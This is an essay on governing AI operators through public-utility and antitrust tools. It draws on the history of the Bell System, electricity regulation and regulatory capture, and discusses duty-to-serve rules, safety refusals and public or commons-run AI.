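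The same groups won every race in safe seats, which White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, dismisses as races they were always going to win. That is right if the aim was to change who got elected. But a donor may instead want friends in office when Congress writes an AI bill, and a member in a safe seat is likely to stay for many years. A fairer test of lasting influence would compare the votes on AI, from January 2027, of members who received the money and similar members who didn't.

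The industry lost more clearly on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about them in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These towns aren't a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opposition is already strong. A developer that loses in one town can also build in another. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, believes that anger about data centres also helped Democrats in larger races. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, saw little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests.

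The data-centre votes are also some evidence of how much chatbots influence opinion. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the operators had a great deal of money at stake in these measures. If supplying answers gave them easy control over opinion, this was a good occasion to use it. Either they didn't try, or they tried and it made too little difference to overcome people's worries about electricity bills, water and noise. Voters could judge those issues for themselves, but would find it much harder to check a chatbot's answers about a foreign war or an unfamiliar candidate.

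## Whether public-utility law can restrain the operators

A town can refuse an operator permission to build, but it can't make the operator charge fair prices or keep serving a customer it dislikes. Legislatures have imposed such duties on railways, telephone companies and power companies for well over a century. Some lawyers want legislatures to impose them on AI operators too, and think that who gains from AI will depend largely on whether they do.

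Narechania and Sitaraman make the fullest version of this case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI is concentrated for reasons that change slowly, such as the cost of chip factories and data centres, so legislators don't have to wait for the technology to settle. They also think waiting is dangerous because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which legislators know too little to regulate a technology when it is new, and by the time they know enough, its owners may be powerful enough to block the rules.

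The claim that concentration is stable is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models, where OpenAI lost its lead in business spending within two years. But a change of leader may not help a start-up that needs the best model this year. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) call a market like this a "serial monopoly", in which each company has a monopoly for a few months after a major release.

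### Six tools and where they might fit

| Tool | What it means | Where it might fit in AI | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | The operator accepts every customer who pays and keeps to the rules | Cloud, and models that many firms build on | Inns, railways |
| Equal terms | Similar customers get the same price, speed and quality | Chips while they are scarce, cloud, models | Railways, telephones |
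| Price control | A regulator limits what the operator charges | Cloud, if competition fails | Railways, electricity |
| Separation | The owner of a network stays out of businesses that depend on it | Between cloud and the layers above | Railways, Bell |
| Interconnection | Rival systems have to work together | Cloud, and the interfaces to models | Telephones |
| Public supplier | A public body sells the service alongside private companies | Cloud, models | Electricity |

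These tools often depend on one another. Take the operator that could sell a legal-software firm access to its model for $80 a contract. Under an equal-terms rule, it could raise the price to $95 for everyone, including its own legal division. The firm has $20 in other costs and can charge only $100 a contract, so it would lose $15 on each one and close. The operator's division would also lose $15, but only on paper, because the $95 goes to its parent, and the company as a whole would still make $70 a contract.

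Price control or separation could stop this. Separation would work because an independent legal division couldn't survive on paper losses. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation where it is practical because it is easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a cloud company sells a model, but has to study many records to find out whether it gives its own model faster chips. Their precedent is a 1906 law that stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had an interest in. They would leave chips and cloud together for now, because a company that designs both may do each better.

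Price controls currently suit AI badly because its costs are falling so fast. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, compares cloud companies with the railways that once carried 90% of America's coal and whose prices were regulated. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold in a year, and the cost of hauling coal didn't fall that fast. At that rate, if a regulator took nine months to set a price based on the operator's costs at the start, the price would be about seven times too high when it took effect. Regulators could more easily control the hourly rent of a chip than the price of an answer.

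Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface for interconnection, so that software written for one company's model can send requests to another's. Many operators already accept similar formats, and Britain and the EU are working on the harder problem of switching between cloud providers.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law for models. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, access and the versions of a model they can use. An operator could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as it offered everyone the same choice. When chips were short, it couldn't favour companies it had invested in. It also couldn't use private information from a customer's product to compete with that customer, and it would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service.

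They say this would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have made the decision much harder to defend, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI wasn't similarly situated to Cursor. The draft also sets no minimum company size. Its definition covers anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines, so a start-up with five employees would have the same duties as Google.

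### What restraining Bell achieved

The telephone industry is the best test of these tools, because American governments tried several of them on the same company. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T agreed to open its long-distance lines to independent companies, sell its controlling stake in Western Union, and stop buying competing telephone companies.

Officials soon weakened the ban on purchases. They let AT&T buy an independent's telephones if it sold an equal number elsewhere, so the two sides could trade towns until each had a monopoly in its own. In 1921 Congress exempted approved telephone mergers from antitrust law, and federal regulators approved 271 of AT&T's next 274 purchases. The interconnection rule may also have helped AT&T, since independents that could use its long-distance lines had less reason to build their own. Nobody can measure this effect properly because the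 agreement applied to the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

The next big remedy came out of a 1949 lawsuit in which the Justice Department sought to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment maker. The Defense Department lobbied against a split, and under a 1956 settlement AT&T's Bell System instead had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other companies. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

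In an earlier version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more often than expected over the first five years. The increase was about 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only 6% among large, old companies. In telecommunications, a start-up could now copy Bell's telephone designs for free, but Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and wouldn't connect anyone else's telephones.

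Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. The settlement also covered patents that Bell already held, so it couldn't discourage the research behind them. A government that regularly took companies' patents might get much less research. Even so, the result suggests that open-weight models help firms that can reach customers on their own much more than firms that can reach them only through an operator.

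The 1984 breakup went further by separating Bell's local telephone companies from its long-distance and equipment businesses. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) sorted patents into narrow technical groups. They treated a group as affected if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974, and compared it with other groups in the same branch of technology. Patenting in the two sets had moved together throughout the 1970s. From 1982, when AT&T agreed to the breakup, to 1990, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in the affected groups than expected from the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%).

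Many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a composite of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted so that its patents matched Bell's before the breakup. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this composite, a fall of 24%. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than a second composite, which Watzinger and Schnitzer built from a different mix of companies for that comparison. Other companies' extra patents far outnumbered the ones Bell no longer filed.

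The local companies' purchasing helps explain the increase. They bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. Regulators had spent decades trying to achieve this with rules on Bell's conduct. The drop is fairly good evidence for Narechania and Sitaraman's preference for separation, although the breakup also required the local companies to give every long-distance company equal access.

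The 19% increase in patenting may not all be due to the breakup, because software patents, new rules for data services and a new patent court arrived at about the same time. Leaving out software and data patents reduces the increase to 16%. Other telecommunications companies also spent a larger share of their sales on research, so they probably weren't just filing more patents for the same amount of work. But engineers who moved into telecommunications from neighbouring fields would add patents to the affected groups and remove them from the comparison groups, which would exaggerate the total gain. The estimate also leaves out telephone bills and the cost of the breakup itself.

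One breakup is also a very small sample. Watzinger and Schnitzer used a similar method on the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil and found a 15% rise in oil patents. Still, ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), an article about their research, warns that breakups can be enormously expensive and governments should use them only when nothing cheaper will work. Later mergers can also undo a breakup. One of Bell's seven regional successors bought several of the others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

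The breakup left local wires as monopolies, so in 1996 Congress required their owners to lease them to rivals at prices based on cost. From 1999, a rival could rent just the part of a line that carried broadband instead of the whole line. Federal regulators began to phase out that last rule in 2003. In a 2008 study, the economists Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan compared broadband over telephone lines with cable broadband, since cable companies had never had to share their lines. Telephone-line subscriptions grew faster once the rule ended, and by the end of 2006 they were 65% above their earlier trend. But that trend was projected as a straight line, which is a poor forecast for a young market, and companies were also cutting prices and raising speeds for other reasons.

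British evidence is more favorable to sharing. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) compared areas where rivals had put their own equipment into BT's telephone exchanges with areas where they hadn't. Sharing increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, but it continued to improve speeds. Rivals chose which exchanges to enter, so the areas may have differed in other ways.

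Both results are plausible. Sharing helps customers use a network that already exists, but it may weaken the owner's reason to improve it. That weaker incentive could be a bigger problem in AI than in telephones, because copper wire lasts for decades, while an operator that had to rent out its chips at cost would soon have to decide whether to buy the next generation.

### Electricity, where the industry asked for regulation

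In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, told other power-company executives that they should accept state regulation of their prices in return for exclusive territories. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions power over electricity prices in 1907, and many other states soon followed.

Insull and his competitors then built holding companies, which owned shares in other companies and often produced nothing themselves. If a power company has $100 million of equipment, half of it paid for with bonds and half with voting shares, anyone with just over $25 million of the shares controls it. If a holding company owns those shares and raises its own money in the same way, an investor can control the holding company with just over $6.25 million of its shares. With two more layers, an investor can control the original $100 million of equipment with about $390,000.

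State regulators could inspect a power company but had little authority over the holding companies that controlled it, which charged it for loans and engineering advice. Regulators often had to let the power company pass these charges on to customers. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business. Samuel Insull's holding company collapsed that year and wiped out many small investors.

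Congress responded in 1935 with the Public Utility Holding Company Act. It limited most groups to one connected power system, restricted how many layers of holding companies they could have, and put deals between related companies under federal supervision. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. For decades the law kept the industry's structure simple enough for state regulators to understand. Congress repealed it in 2005.

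A regulator of AI could easily face the same problem. If it controlled only what a cloud company charged, the company could buy chips or models from its own parent at an inflated price and report that price as a cost.

It is less clear whether the state commissions lowered prices. In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices from 1912 to 1937 in states with and without commissions, allowing for differences such as fuel costs and city size. They found no significant effect. Their paper, *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, became famous as evidence that regulation does nothing.

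Stigler and Friedland's study was weaker evidence than it seemed. Many cities in states without a commission controlled prices through the permits they gave power companies, so the study was partly comparing two kinds of regulation. Sam Peltzman, a colleague and admirer of Stigler's, reported in 1993 that they had also miscalculated. The corrected figures suggested that prices were lower under regulation, though with a lot of uncertainty.

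Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study is harder to reconcile with the case for utility law. He found that states that adopted regulation early had lower prices and profits beforehand than states that adopted it late, and that the early adopters' prices and profits rose afterwards. This is what one would expect if power companies wanted protection from competition, but it could also mean that fierce competition had pushed prices too low to last.

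### Captured regulators, overbuilding and protected monopolies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler gave a reason to expect such results. If a rule adds $5 a year to the bills of ten million customers, the companies gain $50 million. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting over $5, but the companies will hire lobbyists. Stigler concluded that industries usually get the regulation they want, an outcome economists call regulatory capture.

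The clearest example of regulators protecting companies from competition is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and let no new airline into the main long-distance business between 1938 and 1978. AI operators may want something similar. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. He may have been sincere about the dangers, but Insull's offer is a good reason to check whether such a licence would also keep out new suppliers.

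Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson (1962) identified a different problem, which can arise even if the regulators are honest. Traditional price control lets a company recover its running costs and earn a set return on its investment. Suppose an operator can meet demand with $10 billion of data centres that cost $3 billion a year to run, or with $15 billion of data centres that cost $2.8 billion a year to run. Investors require a return of 8%, but the regulator allows 10%. Ignoring depreciation:

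| | Smaller investment | Larger investment |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs plus 8% for investors | $3.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| What customers pay | $4.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Extra profit for the operator | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion |

The operator earns more from the wasteful plan. Economists who looked for this effect in American power companies got mixed results, partly because regulators take time to adjust prices and a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. Regulators can also refuse to let a company charge customers for unnecessary equipment. But they would struggle to judge how many data centres are too many when the operators themselves disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars.

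FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, paid about $60 million in bribes to a political group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In 2019 he pushed through a law that awarded struggling power plants about $1.3 billion, or about $22 for each dollar of the bribes. Most of the money was for two nuclear plants owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. Householder was sentenced to 20 years in prison, and the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidies before the plants received them.

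This only partly fits the theory of capture. The company wanted help because the nuclear plants sold power in a competitive market, and a company under no special regulation can also bribe a speaker. The payment to the future regulator is the better example, because the power to set prices made him worth paying.

Supporters of utility law have some good replies to the charge that industries capture their regulators. Sitaraman points out that the law was always meant to help business as well as consumers, for instance by giving firms that use a network reliable service at a fair price. Evidence that an industry benefits from regulation therefore doesn't prove that it has captured the regulator. Capture also isn't always permanent. Congress opened the airline business to newcomers in 1978, and the government broke up Bell when it was the country's largest private company.

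The critics' evidence also counts against some tools much more than others. Averch and Johnson's argument applies when regulators base prices on a company's investment, and the airline example applies when newcomers need permission to enter. A rule that bars cloud companies from selling models requires neither price-setting nor entry permits. An equal-terms rule doesn't either, although someone must still judge which customers are similar, and operators will try to influence that person. Legislators worried about capture should therefore begin with these two rules and grant no exclusive territories.

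### A duty to serve and a reason to refuse

Utility law was mostly written for services that do the same thing for everyone. A power company doesn't have to ask what a customer plans to do with electricity, but an AI operator may have to refuse a request for help with a bioweapon. A strict duty to serve would forbid that refusal, while a broad right to refuse would let an operator turn away any customer it didn't want by calling them dangerous.

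Railways have dealt with a version of this problem. Chlorine gas is essential for treating water, but a leaking tank car can kill many people. In 2009 Union Pacific asked American regulators whether it had to carry chlorine on some very long routes, and they said it did. The railway can't refuse chlorine as too risky if the customer follows the safety rules for tank cars, which other officials set.

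The telephone industry offers a second model. Police wanted telephone companies to cut off bookmakers, who needed telephones. Under a 1961 federal law, a company must disconnect a line when a law-enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court to restore the service. The telephone company doesn't have to judge its customers or listen to their calls.

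Both models separate the decision to refuse service from the company's commercial interests. They are harder to apply to AI. Chlorine can be identified by its label, and a bookmaker keeps using the same line, which leaves time to investigate. An AI operator may have only seconds to judge a request, and an honest biologist and a terrorist could ask the same question.

Mistakes would also be common. Suppose an operator has ten million customers, of whom 100 are planning something terrible, and its screening catches 90% of them but also flags one innocent customer in a thousand. If every flagged customer lost service at once, the operator would cut off 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the cut-offs would be mistakes. But letting everyone keep full service until a hearing would give the 90 weeks to do harm. A better rule would let the operator block the dangerous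 kind of request immediately but leave the rest of the account working while someone reviews the case.

Ramzanali and Rajan deal with this mainly through exceptions. Their draft wouldn't require an operator to serve companies under sanctions or controlled by a foreign adversary, and wouldn't stop it from protecting against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" or responding to security incidents. These exceptions cover a criminal who asks for malware, but they fit less well when a lawful customer with good intentions wants something that would be dangerous if it leaked.

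Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview would be a hard case under the draft. A bank outside the programme could complain that a competitor received a version it was denied, and that some partners were Anthropic investors. Anthropic would reply that it was preventing security incidents. The draft leaves enforcement for later, so it doesn't settle who would judge that claim or what evidence Anthropic would have to provide, and those details matter more than the wording of the exception.

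A legal right to AI would sharpen the conflict. Crowcroft and colleagues, who want such a right, note that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on suppliers but doesn't guarantee anyone access. A right to basic assistance would be fairly easy to reconcile with safety, but a right to the most capable model would be harder.

### Is it safer to have few suppliers?

Concentration also makes misuse easier to prevent, because a government can inspect five operators much more thoroughly than five thousand. Narechania and Sitaraman accept this point even though they want more competition. They suggest that if bad actors are the main worry, governments could focus on the bottlenecks that all users rely on. For example, the law could make cloud companies liable for what their customers do, or require users to have a licence. They add that the cost of complying might keep out new suppliers.

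If each supplier has a 2% chance each year of leaving a serious hole in its safeguards, and these failures are independent, the chance that at least one of five suppliers does so in a given year is about 10%. With fifty suppliers, it is about 64%. An attacker needs only one weak supplier, so having more suppliers can weaken security even when it benefits customers.

But the same five operators would have much more power over everyone else, and a government that wanted to abuse AI would need to command only five companies. A flaw in a widely used model could also affect hospitals and armies everywhere at once. Economic Security Project quotes Sitaraman's warning that concentration leaves the US government dangerously dependent on a few companies that might not share the country's interests. Spreading supply across more companies reduces these risks but increases the risk from a careless supplier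 or a criminal customer.

Open-weight models weaken the security case for concentration. If they stay only months behind the best models, keeping the best models with a few suppliers may delay misuse only by months. That delay could still be very valuable if defenders use it to repair software, as the Mythos partners were supposed to, but it is a poor reason to protect the operators from competition permanently.

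The choice can also differ by layer. Large open-weight models still need many chips, most of which sit in data centres that are hard to hide. A country could therefore have dozens of competing model companies while its inspectors concentrated on far fewer cloud providers. Those providers would then need strict rules requiring them to offer customers equal terms, because they would have both market power and an official reason to examine their customers.

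### Public computing and shared models

Some people would rather build an alternative to the operators than regulate them. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* defines public AI by three features: affordable access for everyone, public control over its development, and permanent funding for what it produces. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a study of government-led programmes in nine countries. A public supplier can also help people who never use it. If the benefits ministry could buy its summaries from a public cloud at cost, a private operator would have to keep its price close to that.

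The history of rural electrification in the United States is somewhat encouraging. In the mid-1930s only about one farm in ten had electricity, because private companies expected to lose money on long rural lines. The federal government then lent money to cooperatives owned by their customers, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten were connected. The country also got much richer in those years, so the loans were not the only cause.

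Public computing can handle dangerous uses fairly well if it serves research. A scientist usually applies for time on a public supercomputer and describes the project, so staff can ask questions before anything runs. A refusal by a public body is also easier to challenge than one by a company. In the United States, Parler could have made the free-speech claim against a government cloud that it couldn't make against Amazon. But project reviews are far too slow for a ministry with a million letters to process, and a public service that accepts everyone would need the same screening as a private operator and would make the same mistakes.

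A public cloud barely changes how easy AI is to inspect, since it adds one large supplier in a known place. The greater danger is that a government could read users' requests and cut people off without an operator's cooperation, so opposition parties and journalists might reasonably prefer a private company. A public cloud would be much safer under an independent board, with technical limits on what its staff can see.

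Some programmes wouldn't create a new supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman say it is unclear whether the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers access to computing, would have the government run its own machines or buy time from the big cloud companies. If the government only bought time, researchers would pay less, but the operators would gain another large customer. Sitaraman, in *Public Options*, also lists dependence on companies among the trade-offs governments face when designing these programmes.

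A commons is a resource that its users govern together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. Those communities usually had clear membership, rules that members could change, people who checked for abuse, and penalties that began small and grew with the offence.

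Suppose twenty hospitals own a medical model together and run it on shared machines. They know who the users are, and they can warn or suspend a hospital that misuses the model. None of them has to fear being shut out by a supplier that favours its own product. This arrangement looks better than a private operator or a state cloud on both access and misuse. But it works because the group is small and can exclude outsiders, so a clinic that isn't a member has no right to the model.

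The hospitals could instead publish the model's parameters. The clinic could then use the model freely, but so could anyone else, and the hospitals couldn't suspend anyone's access. BigScience, an international group of researchers, published a large language model called BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that forbids various harmful uses, but the group can't see who breaks those terms on a private computer. Publishing disperses supply as widely as possible, which best protects users from being cut off but makes inspection hardest. Publishing makes sense for a model that summarises letters, but much less sense for one that can hack into banks.

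Garrido-Merchán also names access to computing and free-riding, where people use a shared resource without contributing to it, as limits on the idea. The farmers' cooperatives had a similar problem with access to electricity. Many owned the local wires but bought their power from somebody else, often a private company that had refused to serve them. The hospitals would have to buy their chips from Nvidia or rent them from a cloud company, and would still need a fair price and some assurance that the supply wouldn't stop.
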